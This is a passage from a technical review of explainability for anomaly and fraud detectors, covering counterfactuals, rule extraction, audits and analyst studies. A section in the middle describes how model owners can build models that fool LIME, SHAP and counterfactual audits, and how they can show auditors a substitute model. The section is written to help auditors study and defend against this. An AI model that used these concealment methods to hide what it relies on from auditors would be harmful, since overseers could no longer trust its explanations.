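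Even a W of 1 wouldn't establish faithfulness. A program that always listed the features in alphabetical order would get a W of 1 regardless of how the models worked. An explainer that made the same mistake with all 100 models would also look perfectly stable.

Instability also doesn't show that an explainer is wrong. If two of the models rely on different features, a faithful explainer has to give different lists, as the theorem about correlated features implies. Lin and Wang recommend extra scrutiny before a lender gives customers a reason whose rank is unstable. That is sensible, but the scrutiny should include the models, because a refusal whose main reason depends on a random seed is a problem even if every explanation is accurate.

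### Choosing a measure for a credit notice

Shanklin and colleagues think the search for one correct measure of faithfulness is mistaken, because a list of features doesn't make clear what is being claimed about the model. They show that eight published measures differ in which altered cases they compare with the original, which model responses they count in the explanation's favour, and how they combine the results. Each of these choices must then be justified by the explanation's form, its purpose and the rules that apply to it.

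Their example is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to select the reasons given in the notice, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. The method groups related features into factors, uses Shapley values to divide the gap between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile, and names the factors with the largest shares.

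The Wells Fargo researchers illustrate their method with a strong applicant as the reference profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature. Shanklin and colleagues first argue that the reference applicant should only just qualify, because a notice is supposed to explain why this person was refused rather than approved. The Wells Fargo method allows for such a profile.

How an explanation should treat combined effects is harder to settle. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. Shapley values split the 4 equally, so history and credit use get 2 each, and a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either the history or the credit use would lower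 the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the lender's record of credit use is wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

The earlier measures also give conflicting results here. Missed payments and inquiries score better on sufficiency, because alone they preserve 5.5 of the 9.5 points, while missed payments and credit use preserve only 3. But missed payments and credit use score better on comprehensiveness, because replacing them removes 7 points, compared with 5.5 for missed payments and inquiries. A lender could cite either result as proof that its notices are faithful.

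Ranking each factor by what correcting it alone would achieve doesn't always work either. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one changes nothing. Neither factor would then get any weight in the ranking for that penalty, even though together they explain it. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't propose a replacement rule. A lender that keeps the Shapley ranking would have to explain why dividing up responsibility for the score should decide which reasons the applicant sees, and how those reasons help the applicant correct an error or qualify next time.

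## Are counterfactuals and extracted rules more faithful?

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to change to get a different decision, which is often what an applicant who receives a credit notice wants to know. An auditor can check it by running the model on the changed case. Unlike attributions, surrogate rules describe how a detector treats every case, so anyone can compare the rules' decisions with the detector's. Both forms are easier to test than a list of attributions, but passing the test proves less than it seems to.

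### The smallest change that clears an alert

Suppose a case x raises an alert because its score s(x) is above a threshold t. A counterfactual search looks for

> the case x′ closest to x for which s(x′) ≤ t

A counterfactual search only needs to submit altered cases and read their scores, so it works with any detector. *Ano2Rule* (Li, Zhang and colleagues) credits Wachter and colleagues with formalising the approach.

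A counterfactual is true of the model by construction, and anyone can check it by resubmitting the changed case to see whether the alert goes away, as with the 1980 date of birth on the sofa order. It also explains the alert and not just the score, so if the bank lowers its threshold, a larger change may be needed.

A counterfactual works well when a payment's foreign IP address and foreign phone number would each have raised the alert alone, because it has to change both to clear the alert. But if only the combination raises the alert, changing either one clears it. The search then returns a single change, and the reader doesn't learn that the other feature was also necessary.

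The two thermometers show how much a true counterfactual can leave open. The detector's score is (x₁ − x₂)², the readings are 5 and 1, and an alert goes off above 4. Each of these changes brings the score from 16 down to exactly 4:

| Altered readings | Sum of the changes | Straight-line distance | Thermometer that seems to be at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2 | 2 | The first, which reads too high |
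| (5, 3) | 2 | 2 | The second, which reads too low |
| (4, 2) | 2 | 1.4 | Both |

All three counterfactuals are correct, and they suggest different repairs. The detector's output can't distinguish between them because it depends only on the difference between the readings. Which one a search returns depends on its definition of "closest". A search that minimises the straight-line distance returns (4, 2). One that changes as few features as possible returns (3, 1) or (5, 3), possibly depending on which it tries first. The result also depends on the units. If the second thermometer reports in Fahrenheit, moving it by 2 degrees Celsius counts as 3.6, so a search that adds up the raw numbers will always change the first reading.

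SHAP's results for this alert also depended on an arbitrary choice, but an even split at least shows that both readings were involved, while a single counterfactual hides the tie. The method DiCE addresses this by returning several counterfactuals. An engineer who sees both (3, 1) and (5, 3) knows that the alert doesn't identify the broken thermometer. But with 300 features, there may be thousands of ways to clear an alert. Somebody still has to choose which few to show, and a dishonest operator could choose convenient ones.

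### Changes that only fool the detector

None of the three altered cases is really normal. The thermometers usually agree, but they are still 2 degrees apart because the search stopped as soon as the alert cleared. In *Ano2Rule*, Li and colleagues reduce this problem by moving each changed value further into the normal range by 5% of the range's width.

A harder problem is that the search relies on the detector's scores even for off-distribution inputs. With hundreds of features, some small change may lower the score by exploiting an error in the detector, and the search will return that change if it is the smallest one that works. In images, the result may look like static noise, as Ji, Xue and colleagues (2024) point out in *AR-Pro*. It can also be an adversarial example that looks just like the original, as in the wire-mesh experiment. An auditor looking for weaknesses would want to see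 such a change, but it doesn't help an engineer find the damage.

Developers respond with *plausibility constraints*. These may forbid impossible values such as negative amounts, limit the number of features that can change, or require the altered case to resemble normal data. The constraints make counterfactuals more useful, but they bring in information from outside the detector. Given the thief's sofa order, a program that produces realistic orders might replace both the 1900 date and the freight forwarder's address, since normal orders rarely have either. The new order no longer triggers the alert, so it passes the basic check, but the reader would wrongly conclude that the address had mattered to the detector.

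The auditor can catch this by undoing the changes one at a time. Restoring the warehouse address leaves the alert cleared, while restoring the 1900 date brings it back.

### Repairing an anomaly

AR-Pro is a method designed for anomalies. It produces a "repair", meaning a version of the case as it should have looked. It applies to detectors whose score is a sum of separate scores for each feature, sometimes with an extra term for the whole case. An autoencoder's squared errors are an example. AR-Pro marks the features with unusually high scores as the anomalous region, then looks for a repair that meets four conditions:

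- The total score falls.
- Everything outside the anomalous region stays about the same.
- The score of the anomalous region falls.
- The score of the rest doesn't rise by more than a set amount.

The repair comes from a *diffusion model*, a network that turns random noise into a realistic example over many small steps. Ji and colleagues trained the model on normal data only. At each step, AR-Pro adjusts the example to bring it closer to meeting the four conditions, and replaces everything outside the anomalous region with the original data, adding noise to match that step.

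Ji and colleagues tested the method on photographs of 27 kinds of product and material and on three sets of sensor recordings, and 99.26% of its repairs scored as normal. Guidance made the most difference on the sensor recordings, where it raised that share from 2.67% to 95.33%. On photographs, most unguided repairs already scored as normal but changed things that weren't broken. One turned a circuit board around, and another removed a printed label. Guidance reduced the changes outside the anomalous region by about 97%. For one of the two sensor detectors, though, guided repairs typically changed the normal part of the recording more than unguided ones did.

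These results show that the method usually meets the four conditions, although it doesn't guarantee any of them. They are weaker evidence that the repairs are right, because the same detector is used to guide the repairs and to evaluate them.

The detector's feature scores determine where AR-Pro makes changes, but the diffusion model largely determines the new values. If an autoencoder rebuilds the thermometer readings (5, 1) as (3, 3), both readings have a squared error of 4, and AR-Pro may mark both as anomalous. If it does, no reading is left outside the marked region to keep the repair close to the original. The pairs (2, 2) and (5, 5) would both be acceptable repairs, so the result wouldn't show which thermometer had failed.

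### Testing the reasons a language model gives

Researchers have also used counterfactuals to test explanations written in words. Software that monitors bank transactions for money laundering raises many alerts, and staff decide which to investigate. Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, had a language model recommend whether to dismiss, monitor or escalate each alert. The model received the bank's policies, the customer's profile, the transactions, the trigger for the alert and similar past cases. It had to cite items from this evidence in its explanation, and a program rejected citations of anything outside this evidence.

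Torres and colleagues then added two kinds of counterfactual check. In one, the model generates small edits to the facts it gave as reasons, such as removing a suspicious transfer or lowering a trading partner's risk level. In the other, the system removes an item the model cited and reruns the model.

| System | Flip rate | Faithfulness when evidence is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.28 | 0.39 |
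| With retrieved evidence | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| With retrieved evidence and counterfactual checks | 0.58 | 0.76 |

The *flip rate* is the share of alerts for which the system found a small edit that changed the outcome from a *validator*. Torres and colleagues describe the validator as a rules engine approximating the bank's policy, a small scoring model trained on labelled alerts, or both. It is separate from the language model and from the software that raised the alert.

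This means a convincing but false explanation could pass. Suppose the language model recommends escalation because of the customer's home country but gives a series of small cash deposits as its reason. Editing out the deposits lowers the validator's score, because such deposits are suspicious under the bank's policy. The edit then counts as a flip even if the language model would still escalate the case. Before accepting an edit, the system also requires the model's new explanation to fit the edited facts, but it doesn't require the model's own recommendation to change. Both the model and the validator draw on the policy, so the model's explanation can match the validator's score even if the deposits didn't lead to the recommendation.

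How closely the validator imitates the language model is therefore crucial. In the same study, 18% of the alerts that a simple rules-based system escalated were correct escalations, compared with 53% for the full system. If the validator worked like those rules, its decisions would often differ from the language model's.

The removal test is better evidence because it reruns the language model itself. It measures whether the model stops citing the removed item and whether its reasoning or decision changes in the expected direction. The first part is easy to pass because the checking program already rejects citations of missing items. The second part requires someone to decide what change to expect. The paper refers to Section 4.7 for the test procedure, but its fourth chapter ends at Section 4.6.

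The rise from 0.57 to 0.76 suggests that the checks made the explanations respond more consistently to the evidence. The rise from 0.41 to 0.58 shows that the system more often found edits that mattered to the validator, but this is partly built in because the system selects edits by that standard. The data was also synthetic, with the main dataset's 20,000 alerts generated from a statistical model of one bank's records. Even a perfect score would only show why the language model recommended escalation, and the monitoring software may have raised the alert for another reason.

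### Turning a detector into rules

A counterfactual covers one alert at a time. Rule extraction tries to describe the whole detector, usually by describing what it accepts as normal.

Barbado, Corcho and Benjamins (2019), in *Rule Extraction in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Model Explainability*, extract rules from a one-class SVM. This detector draws a boundary around most of the training data and flags whatever falls outside. Their method has four steps:

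1. Use the detector's decisions to sort the training cases into normal and anomalous.
2. Group the normal cases into clusters and draw a box around each. A box gives every numerical feature a minimum and a maximum.
3. If a box contains a case that the detector flagged, divide the normal cases into more clusters and try again.
4. Once a box contains no flagged cases, turn its limits into a rule, such as "normal if the amount is between 5 and 400 and the account is 30 to 900 days old". Discard any rule whose box lies inside a larger one.

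If the data contains categories, such as the type of card, the method builds separate boxes for each combination of categories.

The limits that a case breaks then give a simple explanation of the alert. They also suggest a counterfactual, because changing the case to fit within a box's limits should make it normal.

For rules, *fidelity* usually means the share of cases on which the rules and the detector agree. Barbado and colleagues didn't measure it because they kept only rules that covered no flagged cases, so those rules always agree with the detector on the data that produced them. Instead, they created artificial cases near typical real ones and checked whether the rules and the detector agreed on those. On six datasets, their method covered more of the data with error-free rules than other extraction methods did, but it needed more rules. For some versions of the method, the number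 of rules rose abruptly on the datasets with the most features.

The thermometer example shows why so many boxes may be necessary. The detector accepts any two readings that differ by 2 degrees or less, which form a diagonal band on a graph, and boxes can't match that shape exactly. One box that allows both readings to range from 0 to 6 includes the faulty pair (5, 1). Three smaller boxes, with both readings from 0 to 2, from 2 to 4 or from 4 to 6, exclude that pair, but they also exclude (1.5, 2.5), which the detector accepts. Adding more boxes reduces the error without removing it, and none of them captures the actual reason, which is that the thermometers disagree.

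### Rules for security detectors

Extracting rules from security detectors is also difficult because they often learn from normal traffic alone. Most extraction methods fit a decision tree to the detector's outputs, and a tree needs many examples of both normal and anomalous traffic. *Genos* (2024) found that trees fitted only to normal traffic missed many attacks that the original detectors caught.

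Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Security via Rule Extraction*, extract rules by searching for the boundary between traffic the detector accepts and traffic it flags. They first build a tree that divides normal traffic into groups according to the detector's scores. The groups might correspond to different kinds of traffic, such as web, email and database. They then draw a box around each group and test points just outside it, changing one feature at a time in the direction that makes the traffic score as more anomalous. When the detector flags a point, that point becomes the new limit for the feature. If changing a feature hardly affects the score, they set no further limit for it. Traffic that fits none of the resulting rules counts as anomalous.

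Li and colleagues tried this on four types of detector and three public datasets of network traffic, and fidelity ranged from 0.90 to 1.00. When they used the plain boxes without the boundary search, fidelity on one dataset fell from 0.98 to 0.06.

The method explains an alert by finding the group that the case belongs to and listing the limits that the case breaks. For a denial-of-service attack, which floods a server with traffic, the packets averaged 57 bytes against a minimum of about 102, and the connection was far shorter than normal. This fits what security experts know about such attacks. But Li and colleagues wrote the expert interpretations themselves and acknowledge that these may be subjective, so the examples are evidence that the explanations are plausible, not that they are faithful. A similar table in *Ano2Rule*, a later version of the method, shows how easily a reader can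 accept an explanation that looks sensible. It lists three limits that an attack on a web page supposedly broke, but according to the printed values, the attack broke none of them.

The choice of group also affects the explanation, much as reference values affect SHAP. Suppose the two thermometers normally agree, with both reading about 1 or both about 5. A tree can separate these two groups equally well using either thermometer's reading. If it uses the first, the alert (5, 1) is placed in the group around 5, and the explanation is that the second reading is too low. If it uses the second, the alert is placed in the group around 1, and the explanation is that the first reading is too high.

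### A rule that never fires

High fidelity can be meaningless when alerts are rare. Suppose a detector raises 100 alerts in 100,000 cases. A set of rules that labels every case normal agrees with the detector on the other 99,900, so its fidelity is 99.9%, but it explains none of the alerts.

Better rules can even have lower fidelity. If another set catches 90 of the 100 alerts but also flags 200 cases that the detector passed, it disagrees with the detector 210 times, and its fidelity is 99.79%. An auditor should therefore ask what share of the detector's alerts the rules catch, which is 90% here, and what share of the cases flagged by the rules the detector also flagged, which is 90 of 290, or 31%.

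The problem also occurs in published results. In *Ano2Rule*, Li and colleagues extracted rules from an autoencoder trained on traffic from internet-connected devices:

| Extraction method | Fidelity | Attacks flagged | Normal traffic passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method of Barbado and colleagues | 0.889 | 0% | 100% |
| Decision tree fitted to the detector's scores | 0.881 | 0% | 99% |
| Trustee, a method for security models | 0.887 | 9% | 98% |
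| Ano2Rule | 0.927 | 82% | 93% |

The rules in the first row have a fidelity of 0.889 even though they never flagged anything. Ano2Rule's fidelity is only about 0.04 higher, although its rules caught 82% of attacks. The comparison puts the method of Barbado and colleagues at a disadvantage, because that method needs some anomalies in its training data and here received only normal traffic.

Fidelity can mislead in the other direction when a test contains mostly attacks. In the 2023 study, the same method again produced rules that never fired, this time for a one-class SVM. Their fidelity was just 0.0725, so the detector must have flagged nearly 93% of the test cases. Rules that flagged everything would have scored 0.9275. Li and colleagues report exactly that fidelity for their own rules on this detector, even though their rules were much better because they also passed normal traffic.

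Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. Li and colleagues report that, for the same detector, both their rules and Trustee's separated attacks from normal traffic perfectly. Both sets would then have to make the same decisions, yet their fidelity is 0.93 for one and 0.54 for the other. The results support the general finding that searching for the boundary works better than fitting a tree to normal data, but they don't support fine comparisons between methods.

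### The same alerts for different reasons

Rules can agree with a detector on every alert and still give the wrong reason. Suppose the furniture shop records whether each order came by telephone, but the detector ignores that field. It flags telephone orders because they all have the placeholder date of birth, which no other orders have. A surrogate rule that flags telephone orders would match the detector perfectly, both overall and on the alerts alone.

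The difference appears only when somebody alters a case. If the clerk enters the customer's real date of birth, the detector passes the order but the rule still flags it. Counterfactual tests can therefore reveal mismatches between surrogate rules and the detector that measuring fidelity on ordinary data can't. Li and colleagues' boundary search does some of this testing, because it queries the detector on altered traffic while building the rules.

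*Ano2Rule* also includes a test with altered cases. Li and colleagues took normal traffic, set the features that the rules ranked highest to zero, and counted how often the detector then raised an alert. On one dataset, changing fewer than five features made the detector flag every case. But zero may itself be an unusual value, which could explain the alerts. The test also started from normal cases, so it doesn't show which features caused a real alert.

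### Detectors that are rules from the start

If the rules themselves are the detector, there is no separate model for them to misrepresent. *Towards Interpretable Anomaly Detection via Invariant Rule Mining* (Feng, 2022) builds such a detector using decision trees and a technique for finding conditions that regularly occur together. Barbado and colleagues mention another, OC-Tree, which estimates where normal data is dense and then divides it with a decision tree. It outperformed the isolation forest and one-class SVM in a comparison on medical data. *IDSForge* (2026) applies a self-explaining, rule-learning detector to network intrusions.

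Extracted rules can also replace the detector they came from. Li and colleagues suggest using theirs directly in security tools such as firewalls, where checking a case takes only microseconds. If a set of surrogate rules matches its detector almost perfectly, a security team could use the rules alone and have exact explanations. If the match is weaker, the cases where the rules and the detector disagree may include the alerts that most need explaining. A team might keep the original detector because it catches a few more attacks, but the rules can't explain its alerts for those attacks.

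Explanations from rule-based detectors can still be incomplete. When the rules describe normal cases, an alert means that the case failed all of them. Li and colleagues got their best results with trees up to 15 levels deep, which can have as many as 32,768 groups. A complete explanation would have to give a limit that the case broke for each group, so the analyst sees only a selection, usually based on one group. That explanation is exact for the group it uses, but a different group could make a different feature look responsible.

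Rules that describe anomalies are simpler to explain. If a bank flags any payment above 900 from an account less than two days old, those two conditions are enough to cause the alert. But the bank has to know what to look for to write such a rule, or have enough past examples to learn it from, and banks use anomaly detectors largely to catch cases where they have neither the knowledge nor the examples.

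## Can an explanation be made to hide what the model uses?

A model's owner may distort an explanation to hide from an auditor what the model uses, or a fraudster may distort one so that an analyst dismisses an alert. An honest team can also mislead people unintentionally by choosing the explainer or reference values that give the most convenient results. Researchers have mostly studied dishonest owners, using data on credit and criminal justice.

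### Models that decided by race and appeared not to

LIME and many versions of SHAP run altered cases through the model, and many of these cases are unlike the real data. The model's outputs for them affect the explanation but no real decision. A model can therefore score real customers one way and the explainer's artificial ones quite differently.

An explanation can accidentally hide what the model uses. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) warns that Shapley values can be highly misleading if a model's outputs are wrong outside the data it learned from. A model's owner can also exploit this weakness, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. They built models that based every decision on a single sensitive feature, so a faithful explanation would always rank that feature first. The table shows how often LIME and SHAP failed to do so.

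| Data | Feature the model used | Hidden from LIME | Hidden from SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS: risk of reoffending, 6,172 defendants in Florida | Race | 100% | 84% |
| Communities and Crime: 1,994 US communities | Share of white residents | 100% | 100% |
| German Credit: 1,000 loan applicants | Gender | 91% | 85% |

The models built to deceive LIME made exactly the same decisions on the test cases as openly biased models. In one COMPAS case, LIME's attribution for race went from −0.42 to 0, although race alone still determined the decision. Deceiving SHAP changed between 9% and 25% of the biased model's decisions, which was a drawback for the owner.

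SHAP also revealed race in some cases. If it still ranks race first in 16% of COMPAS cases, an auditor who explains 20 randomly chosen cases has about a 97% chance of seeing race ranked first at least once. An auditor who explains only one case will probably miss it.

### Counterfactuals that look equally demanding

Counterfactual explanations can also hide unequal treatment of groups. In *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) studied counterfactual searches that start from the original case and improve it step by step. Using the Communities and Crime data, they built models for which these searches appeared to require about the same amount of change for a protected group as for everyone else. With one common search method, the average change needed was 35.7 for the protected group and 35.3 for the others. But after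 a small, fixed alteration to the starting case, the figure for the others fell to 1.8, about a twentieth of what it had been. With three other search methods, it fell by a factor of 2.3 to 4.5.

The original counterfactuals were still true, since the suggested changes would have produced a better decision, but they gave the false impression that no smaller changes would work. The usual check on a counterfactual, resubmitting the changed case, wouldn't reveal this. An auditor would be more likely to notice it by restarting the search from several nearby points and comparing the results.

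### Checking whether the model behaves consistently

An auditor may be able to detect a model that behaves differently on an explainer's artificial cases than on real ones. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2022) proposes a way to do this. The auditor records the model's decisions on a set of real cases, then checks whether its decision on any other case agrees with its decisions on the most similar cases in that set. If the decisions disagree much more often for the explainer's artificial cases than for real ones, the model may have been built to mislead the explainer.

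The test gives each model a suspicion score. These are the scores for models with and without concealment:

| Data | LIME, no concealment | LIME, concealment | SHAP, no concealment | SHAP, concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.13 |

With the right threshold, the test catches every concealing model and raises no false alarms. For SHAP, any threshold from 0.00 to 0.12 works. For LIME, it must be between 0.11 and 0.12, because a model that hid nothing on COMPAS scored almost as high as one that hid something on Communities and Crime. An auditor with a new model wouldn't know in advance which threshold to use.

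Carmichael and Scheirer also use the test to repair explanations, by discarding altered cases that look inconsistent and generating new ones until enough remain. On COMPAS, this brought race back among LIME's and SHAP's top features. The method needs little data, and worked almost as well with a tenth of the COMPAS cases. But the auditor must be able to query the model freely and must have real cases that the model's owner didn't supply.

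The test may not suit anomaly detectors, which should flag strange inputs. Suppose all of an auditor's real cases come from machines whose two thermometers agree. An explainer submits the artificial pair of readings (5, 0), and the detector correctly flags it. The detector flagged none of the most similar real pairs, so the test counts this flag as inconsistent. The test could therefore indicate deception where there is none. Carmichael and Scheirer tested only simple rules that used one or two features.

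A low suspicion score doesn't prove that an explanation includes every feature the model relies on, either. In August 2026, Kumar and Kasyap reported in *Crushing the Evidence* on tests with four datasets, including card-fraud data. Features that a model secretly relied on received almost no attribution, even when the auditor had full access to the model, and the consistency test raised no flag. Access to a model's internals therefore doesn't guarantee that its explanations are complete. Changing a suspected feature and rescoring the case can still reveal that the model uses it, but the auditor has to think of the right feature and try the right value.

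### Combining two explainers

Another idea is to combine two explainers with different weaknesses. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) multiply each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value. They tested this on COMPAS with models that varied in how well they could distinguish altered cases from real ones, scored from 0 to 1. SHAP began to miss race at a score of about 0.5 and got gradually worse, while LIME worked until about 0.75 and then failed abruptly. The combination's accuracy stayed above 0.8 until the score reached about 0.75, then declined more gradually than LIME's.

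The improvement is modest, and Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test any model built to deceive the combination itself. They also didn't check whether the combination explains models that aren't built to deceive as well as SHAP does.

Multiplying LIME and SHAP scores can even discard the most useful evidence. Slack and colleagues found that models built to deceive LIME didn't deceive SHAP. Suppose LIME gives race 0 and an irrelevant feature 0.42, while SHAP gives race 0.42 and the irrelevant feature 0. Both products are 0, so the combined explanation shows nothing. An auditor who compared the two lists would see that they completely disagree. Models that weren't built to deceive can also produce disagreements, but this one would be worth investigating.

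### Using only realistic cases

A more direct defence is to stop submitting unrealistic cases to the model. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021) does this by replacing the explainers' usual altered cases with cases from a generator that has learned the patterns in the training data. The table shows how often the explainers then ranked race first for a COMPAS model that decided by race. But an owner who expects a particular generator can prepare the model for it.

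| Source of altered cases | LIME, owner expects usual method | LIME, owner expects this generator | SHAP, owner expects usual method | SHAP, owner expects this generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 0% | – | 22% | – |
| Generator based on a neural network | 100% | 0% | 86% | 12% |
| Generator based on decision trees | 100% | 75% | 92% | 21% |

Realistic cases work very well against an unsuspecting owner, but much less well if the owner expects them. An auditor therefore has good reason to keep the choice of generator secret.

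Even when the defence fails to expose the model, it can limit the harm. An owner who prepared for the tree-based generator could apply the biased rule to only 54% of test cases while trying to deceive LIME, compared with 98% for the usual method. For SHAP, the share fell from 80% to 43%. The shares fell because the altered cases look more like real people, so the owner has to treat more real people fairly to avoid detection.

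The auditor needs the training data to build a generator, and Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja recommend making access to that data a legal requirement. The generator also has to learn how the features depend on each other. LIME gained little on the Communities and Crime data, probably because many of the features are shares of one population and must add up to 100%. Fraud data often has similar dependencies. For example, a card can't have more payments in the last hour than in the last day.

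Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, used conditional SHAP, which relies only on realistic cases, instead of a new generator of cases. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether people earned over $50,000. They then made a second version that gave the same prediction for 98.5% of the data, but ordinary SHAP gave sex no weight in this version. Conditional SHAP explained both versions similarly and still gave sex some weight.

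Ordinary SHAP may have been right about the second version. A model can often infer people's sex from other fields, such as one that records whether they are a husband or a wife. The owner could then truthfully say that the model doesn't use the sex field, even though its decisions differ by sex as much as before. Conditional SHAP would be more useful to an auditor looking for discrimination, but it is less suitable for finding out which fields drove an alert, because it can assign importance to fields the model doesn't use.

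### Comparing the audit with live decisions

An owner could also show the auditor a different model from the one that makes the real decisions. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) consider platforms that give regulators a special interface for audits. They prove that an auditor who uses only this interface can't detect a substitute model that meets the standard being checked. Sending more queries doesn't help. The auditor needs a second source, such as the decisions that ordinary users receive.

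A simulation of this substitution used a model that predicts income. The live model gave women a favourable result 24% as often as men, while the version in the audit interface met the required 80%. The live source didn't record gender, so the auditor inferred it from first names with 94.2% accuracy. When the auditor used 127 of 750 queries to compare the two sources, the test detected the substitution 70% of the time. With about 340 comparisons, it detected the substitution every time, but the estimate of how unfairly the model treated women became less precise.

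Even if the owner is honest, inferring gender from names causes some mismatches, about seven in 127 comparisons at that accuracy. The auditor therefore has to know the normal error rate without relying on the owner for it. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that an owner who supplies this figure can choose one that hides the manipulation. The live source must also be genuine, so the owner must not be able to recognise the auditor and give special answers there too.

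The comparison may be easier for a bank's auditor. If the bank stored the exact inputs and score for each past alert, the auditor can resubmit the inputs and should get the same scores. Even one mismatch would suggest manipulation, though it could also have an innocent cause, such as a retrained model or a policy like Stripe's of altering a small subset of reported scores.

Resubmitting past cases wouldn't expose the models that produced misleading LIME and SHAP explanations, because the same models ran in the audit and in live use and gave misleading outputs only on artificial cases. The consistency test can't detect a model substituted for the audit if it behaves the same way on real and artificial cases. An auditor who worries about both kinds of deception needs both tests.

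However, recorded decisions can reveal bias without an explainer. A COMPAS model that decides by race alone labels every African American defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk. Counting its decisions by race would show this, regardless of LIME's output.

Most of this evidence comes from outside alert systems. Kumar and Kasyap used fraud data, but their model was a classifier trained on labelled cases. They cite a 2024 study by Senevirathna and colleagues on deceiving explainers in network intrusion detection. The proof by El-Mahmoud and colleagues shows that the underlying weakness exists in that field.

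Frye and colleagues tested an isolation forest on artificial data in which five of 20 features broke the usual pattern. The detector found every outlier, but ordinary SHAP failed to rank those five features highest in a quarter of cases with little noise and two thirds with the most noise. Conditional SHAP, which uses realistic values, made far fewer errors. This shows that realistic values help find the unusual features, but the experiment didn't involve an owner trying to hide anything. Frye and colleagues could also calculate the conditional values from the formula that generated the data, which a bank can't do.

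### Choosing the most convenient explanation

A model's owner may be able to hide what the model uses without tampering with it. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cooperative settings, where the people giving and receiving an explanation want the same thing, from adversarial ones, where their interests conflict. A bank's developers and fraud analysts usually want the same thing, but the bank's interests conflict with those of a customer who disputes a refusal.

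Bordt and colleagues show how many defensible choices the bank has:

- *The explainer.* Four methods gave one person's income prediction clearly different explanations, although the model and data were the same.
- *The counterfactual.* On the German Credit data, a common type of model had more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant.
- *The model.* Two models that agreed on 94% of predictions in a diabetes dataset could get different SHAP explanations even where their predictions matched.
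- *The reference data.* In a constructed example with two groups of people, comparing a person with their own group instead of everyone moved almost all the credit from one feature to another.

A team can make each of these choices in good faith. But if it tries several and keeps the one that looks best, the result may mislead as much as deliberate deception, and an auditor will find nothing wrong with the code. Alert systems can have the same problem, since SHAP's explanations depended on its reference values in Tritscher and colleagues' accounting-fraud test.

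Bordt and colleagues conclude that complicated models have no unique true reason for a decision, so an examiner can't show that a plausible explanation is wrong. The examiner needs to be able to query the model even to check whether an explanation relates to it. They argue that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the owner's explanations and test the decisions directly.

This argument is persuasive when the owner chooses the explanation, but it doesn't rule out all explanations. If the auditor decides in advance what to compare a case with, an explanation can be right or wrong, as in the thermometer example. Auditors can also use their own explanations to choose which of 300 features to test first. Bordt and colleagues accept that direct tests may resemble some explanation methods, but consider it more important that the examiner designs and runs the tests.

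### A fraudster facing an analyst

A fraudster controls part of the case but usually can't change the model or the explainer. Carmichael and Scheirer mention attacks that change a model's prediction while leaving the explanation almost the same. The explainers in those attacks need access to the model's slopes, which LIME and KernelSHAP don't need. Slack and colleagues cite a study on images in which changes too small for people to see could alter an explanation at will. Neither result shows a fraudster could do the same with a payment, which has far fewer values to adjust than an image. The fraudster also rarely sees the score or the explanation.

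An accurate explanation can help a fraudster too. In the thief's sofa order, a faithful explanation lists the missing date of birth. An analyst who has seen many such placeholders may assume this is another false alarm and approve the order without looking closely at the delivery address. None of the defences against dishonest owners would prevent this, because they check whether the explanation matches the model, which it does here.

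## Do explanations help analysts judge alerts, and can analysts spot a false one?

Researchers test whether explanations help by giving people similar alerts with and without explanations and comparing their decisions. In four such experiments, adding SHAP or a similar explanation to the model's score produced no statistically significant gain in accuracy. The explanations did change the reasons people gave and how confident they felt.

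### Students and simplified alerts

In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) tested 159 people, mostly students who knew the basics of explainable machine learning. The participants judged whether a model was right about its alerts, meaning any cases it had classified as positive.

In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates checked predictions that a person earned over $50,000 a year. They saw ten alerts with the model's score and five features, then each one again with its SHAP values. They were right 59% of the time without SHAP and 61% with it. A follow-up test ruled out a true difference of five percentage points or more. However, the students had answered before they saw the SHAP values, which may have made them reluctant to change their minds.

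The second experiment avoided this problem. Its 57 participants predicted whether pupils would pass mathematics, and each person saw SHAP values for only one of two sets of alerts. Weerts and colleagues again found no significant difference, but the result was much less precise, and SHAP could have halved the odds of a correct answer or more than doubled them.

SHAP did influence the participants' reasoning. For one pupil, 11 of the 29 people who had seen the SHAP value for the number of absences mentioned absences, compared with 2 of the 20 without SHAP. A similar shift appeared in 5 of 14 alerts. In the first experiment, students also trusted the score less when its explanation seemed odd. That is sensible only if the explanation is faithful, because an unfaithful one may lead the reader to dismiss a sound alert over a reason the model never used.

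### The same three analysts, twice

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) worked with three professional fraud analysts at the online merchant from the camera example. The analysts reviewed real payments for which the merchant's model gave an inconclusive score. They worked first with the payment data alone, then with the score added, and finally with an explanation as well. Each explanation listed six features, chosen by SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter. TreeInterpreter follows a case through each decision tree and credits each feature with the changes in score at the splits that use it.

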